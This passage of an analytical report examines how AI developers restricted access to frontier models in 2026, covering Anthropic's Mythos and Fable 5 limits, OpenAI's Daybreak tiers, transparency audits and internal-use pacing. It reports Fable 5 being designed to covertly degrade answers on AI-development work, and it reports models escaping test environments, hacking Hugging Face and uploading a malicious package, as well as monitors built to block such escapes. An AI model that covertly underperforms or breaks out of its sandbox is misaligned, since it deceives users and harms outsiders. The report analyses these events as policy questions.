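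If AISI tested GPT-5.5 with the safeguards off, the test measured what the model can do but not what OpenAI lets the public do with it. This seems more likely, because the public version's filters should stop high-risk work such as taking over a company's network, but it is a guess. If it is right, the two companies had models of roughly similar ability, and OpenAI relied on filters to protect the public while Anthropic relied on a list of approved users. The marginal risk of an unfiltered public Mythos would then depend largely on how easily attackers could get past OpenAI's filters, which AISI's comparison doesn't measure.

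Both results also come from networks without active defenders, where setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The results do give reason to worry about small and poorly protected organisations, and probably few of these were among the first 50 partners.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. One competitor was already close in April, according to AISI's measurements. This shortens the period in which Anthropic's restriction alone could hold attackers back, though it doesn't refute a prediction about many companies.

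### Danger, scarcity, publicity or copying

Anthropic's explanation that the model was dangerous has support from people outside the company. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD repair in the public code and found that the surrounding lines did date back about 27 years. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a common tool for transferring data, who had recently seen AI-generated reports of flaws change from junk to mostly real findings. They noticed this before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and many of the reports presumably came from models that anyone could use. Their experience is good evidence of the danger, but it also suggests that Mythos Preview was not the only source of it.

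Critics who suspect a publicity stunt are right about the incentives. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, although he thought the caution was justified here. The model first became known through a leaked draft post, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes to human error and a misconfigured publishing system. The leak seems to have been unplanned, but Anthropic already warned in the draft that such models would outpace defenders, and it probably expected the warning to attract attention. The danger could still be real even if the warning was also good advertising.

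A less flattering possible explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the public and called the shortage caution. The officials' remarks offer some support for this, and so do the prices. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. Mythos Preview was presumably expensive to run, so a shortage may well have made it easier for Anthropic to hold it back.

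But a shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the restriction that remained after June. Anthropic sold a filtered version of the model to everybody, and the unfiltered version needs about the same capacity. A shortage alone would have given Anthropic no reason to keep the hacking skills in particular from the public.

A similar argument applies to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. Withholding Mythos Preview would have protected Anthropic's investment by keeping those outputs from rivals. Since June, though, rivals have been able to collect answers on almost every subject from the public Fable models. Fear of distillation can therefore explain at most the first two months of the restriction, except for the blocked skills. A safety-minded developer would also want to prevent rivals from copying those skills, because the copy might have no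 safeguards.

The main explanations left for what Anthropic still restricts are danger and the wish for control. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks, as cynics do, why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and looks to economics for much of the answer. The release is consistent with a real danger if the filters work, but otherwise with an exaggerated one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic could have used the flaws for its own attacks and refused that power. Outsiders can check this in part. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic gave up that advantage whenever it told a maintainer. But it kept the advantage of using the model for general work. Its staff could use an early version from 24 February, and Anthropic says the technical staff it surveyed estimated that the model made them about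 four times as productive as they would be without AI. The Glasswing partners could use it only for security. Until Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic was therefore almost alone in having a model of this class for ordinary work. This fact fits the exclusive-control reading better than any other in the case.

### The five features

The restriction did better on some features in October than it had at the launch:

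| Feature | At the launch in April | From 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A general description of the partners | Specific evidence and security measures for each tier |
| Proportionality | Anthropic withheld all uses from the public | It restricts mainly hacking and biology |
| Independent review | Outsiders tested the model but did not choose the partners | The US government helps review the top tier |
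| Equal treatment | Google and Microsoft had access; Anthropic did not name OpenAI | Applicants for a tier face published requirements |
| Sunset term | No date | No date |

Whether the April restriction was proportionate is the hardest question to judge. Keeping a general-purpose model from the public because of one group of skills looks too broad, unless Anthropic had no reliable way to block those skills separately. In that case, it could only release everything or nothing. Anthropic did release the rest once it had filters it trusted, which fits this explanation.

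The research organisations METR and Epoch AI, along with several government bodies, tested what Mythos Preview could do before its launch, but Anthropic itself decided whether to withhold it and from whom. The White House challenged that decision, but it had a stake in the result because government agencies used the model. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

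The choice of partners is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't restricting access to hold rivals back. Google, which builds competing frontier models, got access on the first day, although only to secure its software. Willison would have liked to see OpenAI involved too. Since Anthropic didn't name most of the first partners, outsiders can't tell how it treated its other competitors. Foreign governments have also had complaints.

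The restriction is weakest on sunset terms. Anthropic sensibly made a wider release depend on better safeguards, but it alone decided when they were good enough. In June it went from "not yet" to a public release in seven days, and it could have kept access restricted for years under the same condition.

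## OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes: access by application

Anthropic picked most of the first users of Mythos Preview itself. OpenAI let security workers apply for less restricted versions of its models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it later made part of a product line named Daybreak. An application form is fairer than an invitation in that outsiders know where to ask, but the improvement is smaller if applicants can't work out what OpenAI is looking for.

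### From three tiers to Blue and Red

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access:

- **GPT-5.5** came with standard safeguards and needed no approval.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber** was for vetted defenders. Classifiers blocked fewer of their requests, so they could analyse malicious software or check that a repair worked.
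- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** was a version trained to refuse less, for work such as authorised test attacks. OpenAI offered it as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The standard model refused to write a working exploit. At the second tier, the model wrote one but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI said the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the vetting mostly determined what the model would refuse.

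In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers that require approval. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. Blue therefore adds very little for someone who has to write exploits, though it presumably helps more with everyday defensive work, which the test leaves out.

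GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rates it Critical for hacking on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and offered it first to selected Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers. By early December, it was also offering the model to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service and had announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber.

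The tiers differed by model at the end of November, as this selection from OpenAI's rules shows:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
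| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

### What applicants can check in advance

Individuals, companies and governments can apply, but Red is closed to individuals. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation and security skills, the defensive work it plans, the account it will use, and anything needed to verify its identity or trustworthiness. OpenAI then weighs whether it can verify applicants' identities and trust them, how risky the access would be, how they plan to use it, and how much they could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It listed the same factors in June.

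An individual can check the formal requirements before applying. Applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI explains which keys qualify and names two that don't. The rules on use are also fairly clear. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell or share their access.

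The result of the identity check is harder to predict, because applicants know whether their documents are genuine but not what else OpenAI checks. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then reading that either the identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible, with no way to tell which. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it removed some individuals' Blue access while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. One of them reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check found the account ineligible after more than a month of approved use. Outsiders can't verify either story, and OpenAI may have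 been right to find the second user's account ineligible, but these users apparently couldn't find out why they had been turned down.

The other factors leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The oddest is the ability to strengthen the ecosystem, because it measures how much good an applicant might do, not how dangerous the applicant is. It can be defended on the same grounds as Anthropic's choice of launch partners, whose repairs protect many people. However, it favours organisations that are already large or well known, and OpenAI gives no threshold for it. OpenAI could use it to turn away an honest small firm or a competitor without claiming that the applicant was dangerous. There is no evidence that it has done so.

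Anthropic's October rules for its Cyber Verification Program are more specific here, since they name evidence that a security-testing firm can offer.

### A two-person firm applies

Imagine two people in Nairobi who run a firm that tests the computer systems of local clinics. They would go through OpenAI's published steps roughly as follows:

1. **They check whether Daybreak is available in Kenya.** OpenAI warns that some regions are excluded but doesn't name them in its guidance, so the two may have to start an application to find out.
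2. **They choose a route.** Each could apply for Blue as an individual. If they need to write exploits, they have to apply for Red as an organisation. This rule is clear.
3. **They check that their work qualifies.** The clinics give written permission for the tests, as the rules require. But OpenAI also forbids "customer-facing workflows", and all of this firm's work is for customers. Security vendors can serve customers through a separate partner programme, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes. It is unclear whether a test for a clinic counts as authorised testing or as a service that belongs in the partner programme.
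4. **They secure their accounts.** If they apply as individuals, they buy qualifying keys, turn on the strictest sign-in settings and save their recovery codes. OpenAI describes each step, and the result is predictable. Organisations have a separate procedure.
5. **They verify who they are.** Genuine documents may not be enough, as the forum complaints suggest.
6. **They wait for a decision.** The firm can't predict this step at all. A handful of clinics is a tiny part of the ecosystem, although the clinics may have nobody else to protect them. OpenAI's guidance gives no minimum size or track record and no deadline for a decision.
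7. **They get an answer.** If the verification fails, they can try again only if the system offers it. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. If they get Blue, they still need a second approval for Red and a third for GPT-6 Cyber.

According to OpenAI's *API organization verification*, the company also withholds details when it verifies ordinary business customers, and its staff can't override those results either. The lack of explanation in Daybreak is therefore more likely to come from company habit than from a plan to hide favouritism, though rejected applicants still don't learn why they were rejected.

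A well-known applicant may have an easier time. In July, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, and leading American models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open Chinese model instead, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. By the following week, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into trusted access. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly, because an agent built with its technology had carried out the break-in. The firm in Nairobi couldn't count on similar treatment if somebody broke into one of its clinics.

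### Biology and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI gives its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations. The model helps with drug discovery, genomics and laboratory analysis. OpenAI first limited it to qualified business customers in the United States, and Manufacturing Chemist lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early collaborators. In June, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Organisations without an Enterprise account could use an OpenAI-managed workspace.

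The first principle in OpenAI's *Request access* is beneficial use, meaning that the applicant does legitimate scientific research. OwnYourAI, a website that repeats OpenAI's launch text, gives the other two as strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with business-grade security. These concern whether an institution can supervise its own staff, which is a sensible requirement in biology because the human body can't be patched after a mistake. But it is about as hard to predict who will meet the "beneficial" criterion as who will qualify as "strengthening the ecosystem".

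A laboratory's country still affects how it can get access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic laboratories at American universities, while a laboratory in Nairobi would need an Enterprise or Business agreement. Organisations with more modest needs can apply under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to use its general-purpose models for biology. They must also describe themselves and their plans.

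9to5Google reported that Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Selected security workers got access first. When a developer selects users this way, the people it passes over may never apply, so they wouldn't appear in any count of refusals.

### What a public record of decisions would need

One rejected applicant can't tell whether OpenAI treats small or foreign firms worse than others. That takes figures on many applicants, which a developer could publish in a regular transparency report. A useful report would contain at least:

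- **Applications, approvals and refusals, by type of applicant and country.** The count should include people who gave up or whom the system stopped early. OpenAI checks an individual's plan and security key before it checks identity, so someone without a key might otherwise never count as refused.
- **Reasons for refusal in broad categories**, such as region, identity, intended use or lack of capacity. If many refusals came from a lack of capacity, the developer couldn't attribute them all to danger.
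- **Time to decision**, including how long the slowest cases took. An average can hide a few applicants who waited for months.
- **Appeals**, with the number that succeeded. If applicants can't appeal, the report should state that.

These figures can show a pattern but not its cause. If a developer approved 90% of large companies and 40% of firms with fewer than ten staff, it might favour big customers, or small firms might more often send incomplete evidence. Someone would have to read the application files to find out.

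That requires the developer to keep an audit trail, a record of each decision that an outsider can inspect. It would include the applicant's evidence, the reason for the decision, who or what made it, any later change, and the version of the rules in force. On 21 November, OpenAI's rules gave Blue users standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra without exception. By 30 November, Blue users could get fewer refusals if their organisation also had Red. An auditor who applied the later rule to an earlier refusal would wrongly count it as a mistake.

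The auditor could read a random sample of files, then compare pairs of similar applicants where only one competes with the developer. The log must also be hard to rewrite. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the codes that follow. The auditor must keep a copy of the latest code, because otherwise the developer could alter an entry and recalculate the codes.

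OpenAI mostly publishes results. Its *Daybreak* page reports 65 open-source projects under review, 1,885 issues found, and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. It has no figures on applications or refusals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part, but without the number of applicants this doesn't show how hard it is to get in. Anthropic publishes its ledger of disclosed flaws and the rules of its verification programme. The ledger helps people judge the benefits of restricted access, and the rules help them prepare an application, but neither shows whether similar applicants got similar answers.

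A developer has a good case for keeping some of the process secret, because the more exactly it describes the proof it accepts, the easier that proof is to fake. A foreign intelligence service could register a firm, buy the right keys and describe some convincing defensive work. CNA notes that attackers have already tricked models by posing as defenders.

This argument supports keeping the details of the checks secret, but not aggregate figures. An impostor would learn very little from the number of Brazilian firms that OpenAI refused last year. Where only three firms applied from a country, the figures could expose one of them, so a developer would have to group small countries together and perhaps publish with a delay. Secrecy is also a poor reason not to list the excluded regions, because an impostor can discover them as quickly as anyone else, and leaving them unlisted wastes honest applicants'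 time.

### Daybreak on the five features

Daybreak does better on proportionality than on published criteria. The public can use Astra for ordinary work because OpenAI restricts only its help with hacking. Access also narrows as the assessed risk rises. All Red organisations may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber, which is rated Critical, needs separate approval.

Some security researchers still find Blue too strict. They say its limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. If open models can already do a task, refusing it to a vetted defender prevents little harm. The complaint has less force against the limits on GPT-6 Cyber, which probably adds more risk beyond what open models already pose. In a statement reproduced in Help Net Security's launch report, Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead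 credits the model with finding serious flaws in the browser even after several generations of frontier models had helped to harden it.

OpenAI decides on applications itself. It has agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal systems, but none of them has the job of checking which applicants get access. Their tasks, as listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, concern how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them.

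The record on equal treatment is mixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, Ukraine, the EU's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among its users. Giving allies access first may reflect a real difference in risk or just politics, and the published factors are too general to show which. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, which local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers can register for. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, but it does help organisations that couldn't otherwise afford the tools. OpenAI's criteria don't mention competitors, so a rival AI company can't tell whether it would get the same terms.

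The restrictions have no end date. In May, OpenAI expected access to broaden as its verification and monitoring improved. In some ways it has, but individual access to Red has narrowed. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI noted that some might have it as an exception.

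## Help with building AI: limited for customers, used by the developer

Daybreak and Anthropic's verification programme mostly restrict help with hacking, which can hurt people directly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also limited the model's help with building frontier AI. The customers most likely to need that help are Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's own staff use its models for the same work every day.

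### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic described its limit on help with AI development in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a request about hacking or biology set off a classifier, a weaker model would answer it and the user would see a notice. For requests about AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

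mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, lists the three methods that Anthropic named. It could change the user's request before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity so that it behaves differently. Or it could fine-tune the model, which means retraining a small part of it. The limit applied to work such as designing AI chips, running a training job across many computers, and building the systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

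Accounts of the episode differ on whether Anthropic disclosed the limit. Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page document that the limit existed, but it did not plan to tell users when the limit had made a particular answer worse.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limit: it was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break the terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

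Critics thought Anthropic was handicapping its competitors. The blogger mkotlikov described a model that would "silently sabotage its own performance" if a request looked like competition. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this limit the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. According to Fortune, critics also felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

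The secrecy could itself do harm. An engineer who tests a new training method with subtly worse code may conclude that the method doesn't work and never suspect the model. Someone the classifier flagged by mistake wouldn't know to complain, because the answer would just look poor. Anthropic chose visible blocks for hacking and biology, where the danger is more immediate, even though they are arguably easier to get around, since people can reword a request until the notice goes away.

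### What Anthropic changed on 11 June

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after what *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) calls a massive negative reaction. The revised card of 11 June (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that works like the ones for hacking and biology. In Claude's apps, a blocked request goes to the most recent Opus model, Opus 4.8 at the time, and the user learns which model answered. Companies using the API get a refusal that includes the category of reason, and can choose to have the request passed on automatically.

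Users can now tell a limited answer from a bad one, and can take the task to another company's model. They can also complain about refusals of harmless work. Anthropic admitted that it had favoured broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, which made mistaken refusals likely.

Fable 5 still refused the same kinds of work, and Anthropic's explanation of this safeguard in the card includes no way to apply for an exemption. Because the weaker Opus 4.8 could still try to answer, customers lost only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference should shrink whenever Anthropic releases a better Opus, unless it puts the same classifier on the new model.

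The limit also fits its stated reason poorly. Anthropic worried about developers that lacked adequate safeguards, but the classifier responds only to a request's topic, so a careful laboratory gets the same refusal as a reckless one. A trusted-access tier for developers with good safeguards would be a less exclusive remedy, and Anthropic was already running such tiers for hacking. But Anthropic would then have to judge its competitors' safety, which would be awkward, and no outside body could do it instead.

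### What the developers use themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding tool in February 2025. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders estimated that the share was more than 90% if scripts and experiments were included.

Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but Anthropic said this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

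In September, Anthropic also said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. OpenAI also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

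Staff often have better models than customers do. Anthropic's employees had early access to Mythos Preview, and they also used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. By October, they had three newer models that customers could not buy, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

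Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these figures from informal polls and interviews. They are probably much too high as a measure of research progress, since the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. People may overrate their own gains, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

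### How a lead could compound

Suppose a company's staff work twice as fast as before with their internal model, and a competitor's staff work 1.5 times as fast with the best model available to them. After a year, the company has done two years' worth of work at the old speed and the competitor has done 18 months' worth, so the company's lead has grown by six months. If the speeds stay the same, it grows by another six months in the second year.

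The lead grows steadily in that case, but it compounds if each new model also makes its users faster. In the second year, the company might work at three times the old speed, while the competitor, still using a weaker model, works at twice the old speed. The lead would then grow by a full year of work at the old speed.

OpenAI and Google can use their own internal models, so a limit on Fable 5 affects them fairly little. It matters more to a new company or a university that wants to build its first frontier model. If the gains from internal use compound, the limit could help keep the number of frontier developers small, even if the existing ones stay close together.

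The evidence in spring and early summer suggested that early access did not yet produce a runaway lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos version in AISI's main hacking simulation. In the June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The company had also found no lasting doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR tested the model and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

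In the same document, Anthropic considered AI's help with AI research risky enough to limit for customers, but not advanced enough to reach the corresponding threshold for itself. Both judgments can be right, because a competitor with poor safeguards could be dangerous even at a slower pace of research, but Anthropic applied the precaution only to others.

METR's later findings point to a stronger effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for 11 weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 staff members. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought AI probably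 accounted for most of the current acceleration.

People without access to the internal models could easily have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

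METR's result still doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is compounding, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and competitors may have sped up just as much. Anthropic also told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from AI doing research by itself. But METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Nobody has yet demonstrated strong compounding, but that isn't evidence that internal use makes little difference.

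Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", much the same reason it gave for limiting Fable 5. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because it could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Since both reasons lead to the same redactions, an outsider can't tell how much each of them counted.

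### Company policies and legal duties

Anthropic's main check on internal use is its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company publishes regular risk reports and assesses whether its models could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic sets the threshold for such acceleration, collects the evidence and decides whether it has crossed that threshold.

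METR reviewed two of these reports and found problems both times. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change anything.

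California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of those risks. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law that is separate from its own policy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, takes this as a sign that a company may write one document for the law and another for its real decisions.

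The EU's AI Act is less clear about a model that stays inside the company. Its duties for general-purpose models mainly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. One of the Act's explanatory recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers a model it uses only for research, but a regulator might reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to a product.

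Neither law limits how much better a company's internal model may be than the one it sells. The duties cover assessing and reporting catastrophic risks, which don't include a competitor falling behind.

### Fourteen days before building the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued since September that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he announced the first limit on how soon Anthropic's own researchers may use a new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on five subjects, including government or third-party testing, and lists steps that Anthropic was already taking.

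For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the full passage, in which Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a "first small step".

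The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a rule for the whole industry, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out. He said Anthropic might lengthen it. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors didn't wait would be at a disadvantage. That is a fair argument for starting with a short wait, although its effect is also small.

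Anthropic finished training a new internal model about every six weeks between July and October. At that pace, the rule would have its researchers spend two weeks of each cycle with the previous model and four weeks with the new one. If each model makes them 10% faster than the last, this would slow their work by about 3% on average. With a 90-day wait, they would always be about two models behind.

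Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the promise of a 14-day wait absurdly weak. He imagines that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total, and less if researchers did useful work with the older model in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Both critics judge the rule by whether it would prevent a catastrophe. It is also a weak limit on Anthropic's advantage over outsiders, because researchers regain the new model after 14 days whether or not customers have it.

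Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had already disclosed part of this in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. It wrote that it had "recently" delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect its models against theft. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

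The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did delay something, but notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides when the security work is finished. It makes a similar complaint about the 14 days, because Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, and the same experiment can often serve both.

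Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with staff-like access, could check this line. Anthropic promised them in September and has started working with some. thezvi reports that the labs promised evaluators full access but haven't given it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Another of the steps could widen the gap. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may well be cautious, but if staff keep using a model that the company withholds from customers, their head start grows with every week of delay. Anthropic partly addressed this by also delaying the full internal deployment of one model. A pause that applied equally to capability research inside the company would set Anthropic back more,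 so it would be better evidence that the company was acting for safety.

### Testing, monitoring and the incidents of 2026

Developers have good reasons to use a model before anyone else does. They can't design safeguards for a model they haven't tested, and testers often need a version without safeguards to learn what the model can do. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself and gave outside testers several versions, including some without the training to refuse harmful requests. Everyone would be less safe if Anthropic had to release a model to the public before its own staff could use it.

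A company can also watch its own staff and systems more closely than millions of customers. In September, Fortune (2026) described new monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

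Both companies added these tools after their models had harmed outsiders. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. These incidents happened during testing, which the defence of internal use relies on, so limits on what customers could ask would not have prevented them.

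The incidents are good evidence against the claim that a model is safe as long as the developer keeps it inside the company. They are weaker evidence about exclusive control, since there is no sign that either company wanted its models to attack anyone or gained an advantage when they did. They also support stronger checks on internal use, which would help with both problems because someone who can inspect how staff use a model may notice a dangerous experiment as well as an unfair head start.

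Testing also can't justify all internal use. Safety staff need a new model early to test it, but that is no reason for the researchers building the next model to have it long before customers do.

### One rule for customers and another for staff

Of the five features, equal treatment is the one the Fable limit most clearly lacks. The limit applies to every customer alike, unlike the outright refusals to supply named rivals, but it reserves the model's best help with AI development for Anthropic. The stated danger, that AI development would go too fast, applies to Anthropic too. Anthropic can answer that it has better safeguards than most. It may be right, but that is Anthropic's own judgment, and METR had doubts about parts of the evidence.

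The published criteria improved within two days. Customers now know which kinds of work trigger the classifier, though not its exact limits, and they learn when it has been triggered. No comparable public rule covered staff until November.

The limit's narrow scope makes it more proportionate, since it affects a tiny share of requests and a weaker Claude model remains available for most of them. But the marginal risk is doubtful, because a competitor that can't use Fable 5 can use another company's model or, if it is a frontier developer, its own. Anthropic's argument holds only if Fable 5 is much better at this work than those alternatives, and Anthropic was itself unsure how serious the risk was.

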